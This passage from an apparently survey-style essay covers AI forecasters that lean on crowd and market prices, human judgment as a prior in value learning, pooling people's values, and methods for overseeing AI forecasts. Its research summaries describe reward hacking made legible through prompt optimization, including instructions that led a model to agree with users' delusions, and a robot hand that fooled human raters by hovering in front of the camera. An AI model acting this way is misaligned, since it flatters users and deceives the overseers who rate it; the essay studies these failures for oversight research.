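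The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because entrants in its main tournament have tools. That makes sense for testing who knows more than the market does on the day, but the older price is better for finding out who did worse than copying. In the same analysis, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than an entrant would by copying the older price. That is still about three quarters, though the count doesn't allow for chance or for differences in which questions each entrant answered.

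Cassi and the superforecasters, the two strongest entrants relative to the market, both beat the newer price in tests without the correction (p = 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters). Dominus argues that these two need no correction because they had already been singled out in the earlier dispute. Cassi scored 5.7 points higher than copying would have, and the superforecasters scored 4.7 points higher, so copying alone is unlikely to explain either score.

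The superforecasters also had the market price, and some mentioned it in their explanations. Parity on the market questions therefore means AI and people improve on the same kind of starting point by similar amounts. It doesn't show that either would do as well without a crowd forecast. The human result is also based on only 57 resolved market questions.

ForecastBench's index scores for market questions can't be compared across dates, because the index depends on how hard all the benchmark's questions have been so far. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their advantage over the market hadn't changed. Comparing their April score with Cassi's August score would wrongly suggest that Cassi was still well behind.

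In FutureEval's summer 2026 contest, the ten best bots nearly tied with the professional forecasters. Both teams answered the same questions over the same months, so the comparison does not rely on old human forecasts. The bots' result may also depend less on crowd forecasts. According to Murphy, the questions in Metaculus's spring 2025 bot tournament did not include a crowd forecast. But a bot that can search the web may still find a betting market on the same event and use its odds.

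## Human judgment as a prior in value learning

Forecasters eventually learn from outcomes whether they relied too heavily on a crowd, but an AI system gets no such correction when it advises people on what they should value or answers questions that nobody can check. Its developers can train it only on cases that people can judge, and must hope that it handles the others sensibly. One response is to use human judgment as a prior on how the system generalizes from the cases it was trained on.

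### Generalising as people would

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates the problem with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, but some in the unlabelled ones stand on grass. Two rules fit the labelled set equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other is that a husky is any picture whose bottom half is mostly white.

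A neural network may well learn the second rule. Its architecture and training act as its prior because they influence which rules it learns most readily. People would reject the second rule at once, even if they had never heard of huskies.

The same problem affects models that answer questions. Trainers can grade only the answers they can check, and on those questions a model that gives the answer a person would give may score as well as one that gives the true answer. The two policies produce different answers when the model has information that people lack, which is when its answers would be most useful.

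Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed replacing the network's prior with a human one, and called the idea learning the prior. Barnes, who worked on it with Christiano, calls it imitative generalisation. The method searches for an explanation, z, such as a written guide to dog breeds. The best explanation is the one that maximises:

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the guide before they see any labelled photographs. P(y | x, z) is the probability they would assign to label y for photograph x if they accepted the guide. The sum is over all the labelled photographs. The full expression is Bayes' rule in logarithms, without the constant term.

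Suppose people give the wolf rule a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the white-pixel rule 1 in a million. Each label on 500 photographs of huskies on snow is equally probable under both rules, so the wolf rule remains 10,000 times as probable as the white-pixel rule.

People don't have time to judge every candidate guide against every photograph, so models learn to imitate their judgments:

1. Labellers compare pairs of guides for plausibility, and pairs of labels for a photograph given a guide. Models learn to predict their answers.
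2. A computer searches for the guide with the highest total. Labellers keep judging new candidates so that the models' predictions stay accurate.
3. Labellers use the winning guide to label a random sample of the new photographs, including huskies on grass.
4. Another model learns to imitate those labels and then labels the rest of the new photographs.

In the last step, the model works on photographs from the same pool it trained on. People, not the network, have decided how to apply the lesson from the snow photographs to the grass ones.

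Christiano's own example was forecasting. The data would be several years of past questions, and z would be a few pages of methods, background assumptions and estimates. People would judge how sensible those pages look and then use them to forecast the coming years. Past outcomes would count against a plausible theory that forecast badly, so this would be a structured prior that data could correct.

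Training a model on the same pool of cases it will be used on controls its average error but not its rare failures. Suppose people check 1,000 of a model's answers and it then gives 10,000 more. If one in 10,000 of its answers is disastrous on average, the model has a 90% chance of passing the check and a 63% chance of giving at least one disastrous answer afterwards.

### Explanations too large to judge

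Barnes calls the method more a research proposal than an algorithm, largely because nobody knows what form z should take. A guide to dog breeds might fit in a booklet, but a text containing everything a vision model has learned about images would be extremely long. It's even less clear how to write instructions that would let a person predict how proteins fold.

One reply is to give people AI assistants that find the relevant passages, or to have two AI systems debate what the text implies while a person judges. Another is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People would then judge whether the notes fit the network's structure. They would give a low prior to a network in which a snow detector could trigger the husky detector without any input from the ear, tail or coat detectors.

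The second reply shortens the text, but people must understand a network's internals well enough to tell whether a note is true. Christiano later became less optimistic about compressing the explanation and came to expect that a competitive z would have to look much like a network's own weights. If so, imitative generalisation depends on progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally.

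Even if people could understand every sentence of a huge explanation, they might not be able to judge it as a whole. If it contains 1,000 independent statements and each has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that they are all true is about 0.004%. If the statements are either all true or all false, that chance is 99%. The prior therefore depends on how the statements relate to one another, and people can keep only a few statements in mind at once.

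Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, showed why it is hard to break the judgment into small pieces. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of tiny changes. Each sentence is closely related to its many neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated. There is no natural place to divide the series into groups that people could judge one at a time.

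Checking the statements in pairs isn't enough either. Suppose an explanation of two fair coin tosses contains three statements: the first coin is heads, the second coin is heads, and the coins match. Each statement has a probability of one half, each pair has a probability of one quarter of being true together, and so does the full set of three. If the third statement were instead "the coins differ", the probabilities for each statement and each pair would stay the same, but the three statements couldn't all be true.

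It helps that people only have to say which of two explanations is more plausible, without putting a number on either. But in the coin example, someone who looks at two statements at a time can't even tell which version is better. Irving's problem remains open, and a debater who wanted to mislead the judge could exploit it by citing only pairs of statements that look consistent.

Another objection is that the human prior may be wrong. The data can correct it only where they distinguish between explanations, and the method was designed for cases where they don't, such as the huskies on snow.

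Defenders can reply that every learner needs some prior, and that people who trust a network's prior more than their own are free to adopt it. That is a good argument against using the network's prior by default. But if all the labellers share a mistake, they would have no reason to look for a better prior, so the freedom to adopt one doesn't protect anyone from that mistake.

### The nearest experiment

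No published experiment seems to have tested the full method. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested something related in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. A commenter on a post about the same work, *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, noted big similarities to imitative generalisation and knew of no empirical work on that method.

Biddulph and Carroll kept a language model's weights fixed and had a second, stronger model repeatedly rewrite its instructions to earn a higher reward. Everything the system learned therefore had to go into text that people could read. They deliberately used flawed rewards. In one task, the model earned a reward for agreeing with the delusions of users who trusted AI, but for giving sensible answers to sceptical users.

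The resulting instructions usually described the cheating openly when they caused it frequently. One set told the model to confirm the suspicions of users who followed advice without checking it. Models that had learned to cheat through ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, mentioned the cheating less consistently in their written reasoning. Removing the instructions that caused cheating reduced it and improved performance on the real task, though the program that removed them had been told what kind of cheating to look for. In rare cases, harmless-looking instructions also caused some cheating.

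The instructions correspond to z, but the search had no term for how plausible people found them, and people could only edit them afterwards. The experiment still shows that a computer can search for useful explanations in text, which Barnes had expected to be difficult. Ordinary reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the model as the search did. But in two of the three tasks, no instructions matched the reward that reinforcement learning achieved, so some of what the weights encoded may be hard to put into words. A fuller test would include people's plausibility ratings in the search, then try the resulting instructions on cases unlike the training examples, such as huskies on grass.

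### Human-like similarity and moral judgment

A human prior can also lie in which things a system treats as similar. In the vision experiments, networks trained on people's similarity judgments often needed fewer labelled examples to learn new categories. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether this also works for moral judgments. It describes a robot whose owner scolds it for stealing candy. The robot should infer that the owner would object to similar or worse acts, without trying them first.

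Their theory uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts a score for a new action from the scores of similar ones. In a simple case with two known actions, the prediction is:

predicted score = c_new × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c_old)

The scores y₁ and y₂ are measured from a neutral point, c_old is the similarity between the two known actions, and c_new is their similarity to the new one. Suppose people rate two kinds of theft at 20 and 10 on a scale where 50 is neutral, so y₁ and y₂ are −30 and −40. If c_new is 0.5 and c_old is 0.6, the predicted rating of a third kind of theft is 28.

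A system that wrongly puts c_new at 0.1 will predict 46, which is almost neutral and off by 18 points. If it instead gets c_old wrong by the same amount, and puts it at 0.2, it will predict 21, which is off by 7. Wynn and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, judging correctly how new actions resemble old ones generally matters more than judging correctly how the old ones resemble each other.

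To test the theory, the researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the actions from 0 to 100 and judged how similar they were. A simple learning program then chose actions and received the human ratings, with a little noise, as rewards. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose from ten actions. It learned on 25 of the 50 actions and then faced the other 25 without further feedback.

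The program took its idea of similarity from one of about 20 language models. The researchers measured how closely each model's similarities matched people's, and whether a closer match went with better results. They did this for ten kinds of judgment, using average ratings from 20 people. These are some of the rank correlations, where a bad action is one that people rated below 50:

| Judgment | Average rating, new actions | Bad actions, new actions | Bad actions while learning |
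|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | −0.69 | 0.14 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | −0.51 | 0.22 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | −0.56 | 0.13 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | −0.29 | −0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | −0.34 | −0.18 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | 0.22 | −0.17 |

More human-like models did better on new actions for every judgment except difficulty. Wynn and colleagues suggest that difficulty depends on each person's abilities, so there may be no shared view to learn. As the theory predicts, the match between old and new actions mattered most. For morality, this match had a correlation of 0.77 with the average rating on new actions, compared with 0.50 for the match among old actions only.

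The evidence that human-like models learn more safely is weaker. For morality, integrity, compassion and loyalty, the more human-like models took slightly more bad actions while learning. But when the researchers gradually replaced each model's similarities with human ones, results improved on every measure. Human similarities therefore seem to help, but choosing the most human-like existing model wouldn't guarantee safer learning.

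A control experiment shows that the benefit of using human similarity judgments depends on the task. When the program was learning about morality, it took 38 bad actions in 1,000 rounds using human judgments, compared with 594 when it treated actions as similar if their descriptions were similar in length. When its task was to find long descriptions, it made 72 low-scoring choices using human judgments and 31 using length. In simulations, using sufficiently inaccurate similarities gave worse results than a standard method that ignored similarity.

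The task may also be too easy for modern chatbots, which have already learned a lot about what people approve of. When nine language models played the game directly, most averaged less than one immoral action. The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the results provide little evidence about learning the values of people who judge the similarity of actions differently.

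### When the evaluator is mistaken

Many developers train AI systems on people's ratings of what the systems have done. These ratings can be wrong when raters misunderstand what they see. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the camera and the ball, but people gave it good ratings because it seemed to be grasping the ball from that angle. Showing more people the same videos would not have helped, because they would all have had the same misleading view.

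In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling what the evaluator believes happened. If a robot only hovers near a ball, but an evaluator praises it because they think it grasped the ball, the praise shows that they value grasping. The system should then learn to grasp the ball, whereas standard training would teach it to hover.

In Lang and Forré's model, people evaluate behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is in the hand". Each feature has a value to the evaluator, and the rating adds them up:

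rating = Σ (how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present) × (value of the feature)

The true worth of the behaviour has the same form, but uses the features that were actually present instead of those the evaluator believed were present. Given the evaluator's beliefs, the system can infer the evaluator's values from the ratings and apply those values to what actually happened.

Sometimes more than one set of feature values fits the ratings. Suppose the evaluator believes the hand is near the ball and holding it, and gives a rating of 10. The values of the two features must then total 10, but holding could be worth 10 and nearness 0, or the other way round. If the evaluator also sees a hand that is clearly near the ball but not holding it, and rates that 0, then nearness must be worth 0 and holding 10.

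Lang and Forré work out when this ambiguity disappears. One sufficient condition is that the evaluator's beliefs about the available observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. Formally, the belief vectors have to span the feature vectors possible in the environment. More ratings of the same kind of video don't add a new direction to the span, so they can't remove the ambiguity.

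In practice, nobody can list all the features a person cares about, let alone how strongly the person believes in each. Lang and Forré show that a richer model can replace the exact one if it can represent every set of values and ratings that the exact one allows, and if its own ambiguity disappears. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system. The work is purely theoretical, so it is not yet known whether those representations capture people's mistaken beliefs accurately enough.

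An inaccurate belief model could also do harm by making a system more likely to dismiss correct criticism as the evaluator's mistake. Suppose a robot did grasp the ball, but the evaluator gave it a low rating for gripping too hard. A system that assumed the evaluator had missed the grasp would learn nothing about the grip.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that people's behaviour alone, without their opinions, is not enough to infer their values. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward, which is what a person wants, and a planner, which is how the person turns wants into actions. Many different pairs of reward and planner produce the same behaviour.

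A chess player who loses every game may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it. The player may also have no preference and be following a habit. All three explanations can predict exactly the same moves, so watching more games will never change their relative probabilities.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this isn't enough to infer people's values from their behavior. The hypothesis that people want to do exactly what they do, and do it perfectly, is much simpler than a realistic account of human values and all the ways people fail to act on them. A system that prefers simpler hypotheses could therefore infer that nobody ever makes a mistake.

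Something other than behaviour has to determine which actions are mistakes, and human judgment is the obvious candidate. Nearly everyone would assume that the chess player wants to win. Lang and Forré's method depends on a similar assumption, that evaluators' ratings accurately reflect the features the evaluators believe are present.

These assumptions keep their full influence however much behaviour the system observes, whereas a prior in forecasting usually matters less as data accumulate. People also find it hardest to agree on the assumptions when they matter most. If a smoker says they want to quit but keeps buying cigarettes, some people will regard the purchases as the mistake, and others will think the stated wish is insincere. An AI system that helps people live as they want has to adopt one of these views.

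### Whose judgments, and how to pool them

Averaging people's judgments about a fact makes sense because at least some of their disagreement is error, but when they disagree about values, the spread may be what a system needs to know. Suppose half of a group rates a policy at 90 out of 100 and the other half at 10. The average is 50, which is also what a group with no strong feelings would give. Asking another thousand people would give a more precise estimate of the average, but it would not show that anyone rates the policy at 50.

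The Moral Machine shows how much a crowd's moral judgments depend on who answers. Visitors to this website decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Overall, people preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Wynn and colleagues note that the project also measured how much moral judgments vary between cultures and individuals. For instance, the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries than elsewhere.

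The visitors were volunteers, and many were young, educated men. The averages are precise because there were so many decisions, but the participants were not necessarily representative of their countries. People also might not want real cars to follow the rules implied by their quick choices in an invented emergency.

Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the site's data to build an automated decision-maker. They fitted a separate model to the choices of each of about 1.3 million people, then averaged the models' parameters. This gives every participant equal weight, so countries with more participants have more influence. Averaging within each country first and then across countries would give a different answer, and no one could tell from later accidents which answer was correct.

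Collective Constitutional AI used a smaller but more carefully chosen group. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The organisers chose participants to resemble the adult population in age, sex, income and region. Participants could vote on one another's statements and add their own.

The votes revealed two groups with different opinions, and the organisers favoured statements that both groups supported. They scored each statement by, roughly, multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other has 300. If 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one support a statement, it has 66% support overall but scores only 0.09. A statement that 65% of each group supports has slightly less support overall but scores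 0.42.

Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on principles written by its own staff. The two performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test. These results are reassuring about the model's quality, but they can't show that the public's principles were the right ones.

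This way of pooling protects minorities from being outvoted, but it leaves out the questions on which the groups disagree. For example, statements about whether to put individual liberty or collective welfare first did not make the final list. Users will still ask the chatbot such questions, and its answers will depend on its other training, so leaving a disputed value out of the prior doesn't make the system neutral about it.

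### Distorted probabilities in training objectives

Human judgment may also influence AI systems through the mathematics of their training. People tend to overweight extreme outcomes and underweight ordinary ones, which helps explain why they buy lottery tickets. Prospect theory, a standard account of how people choose between gambles, describes this with a formula for the perceived probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one:

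perceived probability = a^γ / (a^γ + (1 − a)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here, a is the true probability, and γ is below 1 for most people. With a typical value of 0.61, a 1% chance of the best prize gets a weight of about 5.5%. In a gamble with a 20% chance of $100 and a 60% chance of $50, the larger prize gets a weight of 26% and the smaller one only 35%.

*KTO* (2024) argued that successful methods for training language models on human feedback work partly because they reflect human biases in decision-making. It drew on another part of prospect theory, in which people judge gains and losses against a reference point and feel losses more strongly. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) extended the argument to the way people distort probabilities.

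Offline training uses a fixed set of answers, whereas online training repeatedly collects new answers from the model as it learns. Liu and colleagues set out to explain why online training usually works better, even though it is slower and more expensive. They argue that the model's own answers are closer to what people perceive it as likely to produce. They also prove that clipping, a common technique that limits how much training can change the probability of each word or part of a word, is a special case of sampling answers with a human-like distortion.

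They then added the distortion to offline training by regularly updating the older copy of the model against which training measures progress, and by setting different upper and lower limits on changes in probability. Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* reports that a model trained offline beat GPT-4 Turbo on just over 15% of instructions without these changes and on roughly 25% with them, about the same as with online training. In some cases, the new method was more than six times as fast.

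These results show that the changes are useful, but they don't establish that human perception is the reason. Liu and colleagues assumed that people misjudge the probabilities of a chatbot's answers the same way they misjudge those of cash prizes, because measuring this directly over so many possible answers is impractical. Researchers originally introduced clipping to keep training stable, and stability could explain at least part of the benefit.

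The results in mathematics make the stability explanation more plausible. A version of the method scored about 59% on a set of 500 problems, the same as standard online training, while collecting new answers 64 times less often. Imitating human perception would have no obvious advantage here, because a program that checks whether an answer is correct doesn't overweight unlikely outcomes.

Even if the perceptual explanation is right, it only covers how to produce answers that people like. Someone who overestimates a 1% risk may prefer a chatbot that does the same, but would make better decisions with one that gives the true figure. A developer who builds human distortions into training therefore has to check separately whether the model's stated probabilities are still accurate.

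## Overseeing AI forecasters that depend on crowds

A company that relies on an AI forecaster will want to know whether its probabilities make sense before the events happen. It can compare them with a crowd's forecasts of the same events, but this is less informative if the AI has already used those forecasts, because the company is then partly comparing the crowd with itself.

### What agreement is worth

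Suppose a crowd gives an event a 50% chance and is about right. When the AI's research goes well, its own estimate is within 5 points of the crowd's. When the research goes badly, its estimate is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. An overseer thinks good and bad research are equally likely, and sees only the published forecast, which averages the AI's estimate with the crowd's. The published forecast is within 5 points of the crowd's.

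| Weight on the crowd | Chance that bad research would give this result | Probability that the research was good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 20% | 83% |
| 80% | 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 100% | 50% |

If the crowd's forecast is 50% and gets 90% of the weight, the published forecast is 45% even when the AI's own estimate is 0%. The published forecast stays close to the crowd's whatever the AI's research found, so the overseer learns almost nothing from their agreement.

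If an AI publishes a weighted average of its own estimate and the crowd's price, an overseer who knows the price and the weights can calculate the AI's own estimate. For example, if the crowd's price is 50% and has a weight of 80%, a published forecast of 54% means the AI's own estimate was 70%. But an LLM that reads the price in its prompt applies no fixed weight, so an overseer can't calculate what it would have forecast without the price.

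An AI that isn't shown the crowd's forecast still isn't fully independent of the crowd, because it learned from what people wrote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. As on ForecastBench, some of that correlation comes from chance in the outcomes.

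Spiro also compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with the crowd's. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the two had a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few to establish much, but the result fits the idea that the models learned people's biases. A crowd-blind AI could therefore agree with a crowd because both make the same mistake.

### Why include the crowd anyway?

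The best reason to show an AI the crowd's forecast is accuracy, but users can benefit from that forecast without the AI seeing it. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 the median human forecast, which improved their accuracy by 17–28%. Averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better.

A crowd can also limit the damage from a model's odd errors. Tao and colleagues used a question on whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. The canal's rules allowed at most 226, so the answer would be yes only if traffic hit the limit exactly. Every model had this limit in its input, but three still put the probability between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%. Averaging 60% with 6% gives 33%, which is a much better forecast but makes the model's mistake harder to see.

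Another argument is that starting from a crowd's forecast makes the AI's reasoning easier to follow. A reviewer has something specific to check if the AI writes, "The market was at 62%, and I lowered it to 55% because of yesterday's court ruling." This seems plausible, but no experiment appears to have tested whether reviewers catch more errors this way.

### Moving a thin market

Someone who wants to change an AI's forecast could try changing the market price it reads. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long such a change lasts. They randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups, then placed bets that raised the price by 5 points in one group and lowered it by 5 points in another, and left the third group alone.

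The 10-point gap between the first two groups was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. A week after a single bet, an AI that gave the price half the weight would therefore be off by about 2 points. That error is small for most purposes, though Rasooly and Rozzi made only small changes to the price. They suspect that traders would find a very large change less convincing and reverse more of it.

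Within a week, the gap closed by 33% in markets with more traders and by 17% in those with fewer. It also seemed to close faster when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question (47% compared with 23%), though this difference could be due to chance. The average market had only 27 traders when the bet was placed, so larger markets may be harder to move.

Trading volume is an unreliable measure of a market's size because it can include wash trading, in which accounts trade among themselves to create the appearance of activity. Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading may have made up about 60% of Polymarket's trading in December 2024, 5% by the following May and 20% that October (Fortune, 2025).

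AI forecasters could make distorted market prices last longer. In simulations, *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that wealthy traders distorted prices more, and for longer, when other traders followed the crowd and learned slowly. An AI that trades using the current price as its prior is following the crowd in this sense. We don't know whether such AIs have slowed the correction of real prices.

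Hiding the market price from an AI wouldn't protect it from false information that also fools traders. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) describes growing concern about people using invented polls and viral posts to influence election markets. An AI that searches the web could find the same polls and posts.

### Recording the forecast before showing the price

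A developer can use the crowd's forecast and still keep a separate check by storing two forecasts for each question:

1. The AI researches the question with market prices hidden. The system stores its probability, its reasons and the time.
2. The system reveals the crowd's forecast.
3. The AI revises its forecast, or a fixed formula averages the two, and the system stores the result.
4. After the event, the developer scores the crowd-blind forecast, the crowd's forecast and the final one.

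Comparing the final score with the crowd's shows whether the system did better than it would have by copying the crowd. The crowd-blind score shows how well it would do on questions without a market. *AIA Forecaster* warns that access to prices can mask differences in ability. For example, if two systems estimate 70% and 40% on their own, but both put 90% of the weight on the crowd, their published forecasts will be only 3 points apart.

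The developers of AIA Forecaster tried to hide market prices by blocking the websites of the largest prediction markets, but odds also appear elsewhere. Polymarket supplies its probabilities to the *Wall Street Journal* and *Barron's*, according to *Polymarket’s AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026). Tao and colleagues instead removed any search result that showed the price for the question being forecast.

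A developer could also run several agents that can't see the crowd's forecast and give each one different evidence. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that varying the evidence avoids herding and leads to more substantial revisions than giving every agent the same evidence.

The full procedure doesn't seem to have been tested as a method of oversight. The closest evidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who ran one model with and without the market price. To test the models' disagreements with the market, they also simulated betting a dollar on each model's side whenever its forecast, made without seeing the price, differed from the price by more than 5 points. They sold each bet at the next forecast date, usually two days later. All four models lost money, three of them significantly, and prices tended to move further away from the models' forecasts.

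When these models disagreed strongly with the market, the model was wrong more often than the market was. This supports reviewing forecasts that are far from the market's price, but not overriding them automatically, since the best AI forecasters improve on that price.

Tao and colleagues found that the 19% of cases in which the models trailed the market by more than 0.1 on the Brier score accounted for more than the whole gap in accuracy. A forecast can trail by that much only if it is more than 5 percentage points from the market price, so reviewing every forecast that far from the price would have flagged at least one in each of those cases, along with many that did no harm. A threshold based on odds may be better for rare events, because going from 3% to 10% multiplies the odds by 3.6, while going from 50% to 57% multiplies them by only 1.3.

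### Checks that need no outcome

An overseer can spot some mistakes without consulting a crowd or waiting for the outcome. Suppose an AI forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. For each party, it will pay 60 cents for a contract that pays $1 if that party wins. A trader who sells it both contracts collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, whoever wins.

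Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test. They asked models logically related questions separately and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee from the answers. If a model gives an event probability p and its opposite probability q, the violation is:

violation = −2 × ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

The violation is zero when the two probabilities total 100%. It is 0.01, the researchers' threshold for failure, for forecasts of 50% and 60%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also total 10 points away from 100%, but their violation is 0.057 because the measure is more sensitive near 0% and 100%.

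The researchers used ten such checks on several models and compared the average violations with the models' Brier scores. A positive correlation means that more consistent models were also more accurate:

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

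A second way of measuring violations gave correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks combined. Some of this reflects better models being better at everything. Errors on a standard test of college-level knowledge had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores, not far below the combined figures in the table. The conditional check correlated much more strongly, but it was the best of ten on a small set of models, so its advantage may shrink on new models.

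Models often failed these checks. OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed the second check in the table on more than half of the questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent consistency for most of the models it tested, but it used two simpler measures that compare possible outcomes of the same event.

A forecaster can also pass these checks without being accurate. One that always gives 50% passes several, including the second in the table. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, explains the general problem with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. If no set of bets at the forecaster's odds guarantees it a loss, its forecasts fit some probability distribution, but that distribution may be very inaccurate. For example, a 90% chance of war and a 10% chance of peace are as consistent as the reverse.

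Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, show how far apart consistency and accuracy can be. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search and tried several ways of making related forecasts agree. Negative numbers are improvements:

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile the forecasts | −9.3% | −86% |
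| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Adjusting to a consistent set of probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| LLM without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The inconsistency column covers probabilities that should total 100%. Two methods removed all the inconsistency, but one gained little accuracy and the other lost some. The trained model did best because it also read the reasoning behind each forecast. Without the reasoning, its improvement fell to 2.7%.

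Consistency checks have the same problem as crowds. If a system uses them to reconcile its forecasts before publishing, an overseer who applies the same checks will find few failures, whether or not the original reasoning was sound. Overseers should test the unreconciled forecasts or use checks that the developer didn't train on. Such checks may still reveal failures, since Paleka and colleagues found that correcting a model on one check didn't reliably improve it on others.

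### When the answer comes late or never

Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch gave a probability of 7% and Preseen 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is less reassuring if all three relied on the same evidence, such as the long failure to develop a vaccine for the common cold. The outcome won't be known for 14 years.

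Overseers can check parts of such a forecast sooner. FutureSearch's reasoning relied partly on the project's own timeline, which puts commercial products at least five to seven years away. A separate question about whether a product will be on sale by 2033 would test that part. Overseers can also run consistency checks immediately, and Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 of them for questions that resolve by 2028.

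Alexander also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. The AI forecasters put its probability at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander, who supports such a treaty, didn't accept these numbers, arguing that the question was unlike those on which AI forecasters have proved accurate and that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters on AI. Both are fair points, but people can use them to dismiss almost any unwelcome long-term forecast.

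In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. Few markets ask conditional questions, so forecasts from skilled people may be the only available standard for judging AI forecasts on them.

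Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the question that a decision-maker cares about. Suppose the economy before an election is equally likely to be weak or strong:

| Economy before the election | Democrats win | Recession follows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 60% |
| Strong | 40% | 20% |

Suppose also that the winner has no effect on the economy. The chance of a recession is still 47% if the Democrats win and 30% if they lose, because they win more often when the economy is already weak. A crowd that correctly gave these numbers could lead an AI to conclude that Democrats cause recessions.

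The conditional check can detect some mistakes here. The overall chance of a Democratic win is 60%, so the chance of both a win and a recession should be 28%. A forecaster that gives 40% for both has made an error, though the check can't show which of the three probabilities is wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to test causal forecasts directly. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see how the results differ. They can then compare the forecast with the decision's actual effect, but it's unclear how well skill at forecasting a game carries over to elections.

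### How people use the forecasts

These checks help only if people respond sensibly to what they find. In trivia experiments, people saw a panel's votes and combined them with their own beliefs roughly according to Bayes' rule. But the experimenters had told them that the panel members decided independently, and forecasters in a crowd may not do so.

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) tested how people use advice in a game about running a city. Participants made a forecast, saw a recommendation labeled as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, and then forecast again. For example, if someone first expects 100 grant applications, sees a recommendation of 200 and moves to 160, they have moved 60% of the way, so the advice has a weight of 0.6. But all participants did the same tasks in the same order, so a difference in weight between two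 sources could come from the tasks rather than the labels.

A better comparison keeps the advice the same and changes only its stated source. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-examined data from a 2022 experiment that did this and found that people revised their beliefs in similar ways whether they thought the advice came from a person or an AI.

People can also benefit from flawed advice. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with help from an AI model. Some had a good assistant, some had one designed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group had a weaker model that gave no probabilities. The first two groups were 24–28% more accurate than the control group. This result doesn't show that people noticed the second assistant's faults. If many forecasters consult the same assistant, each may become more accurate, but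 their errors may also become more alike.

### When AI moves the crowd

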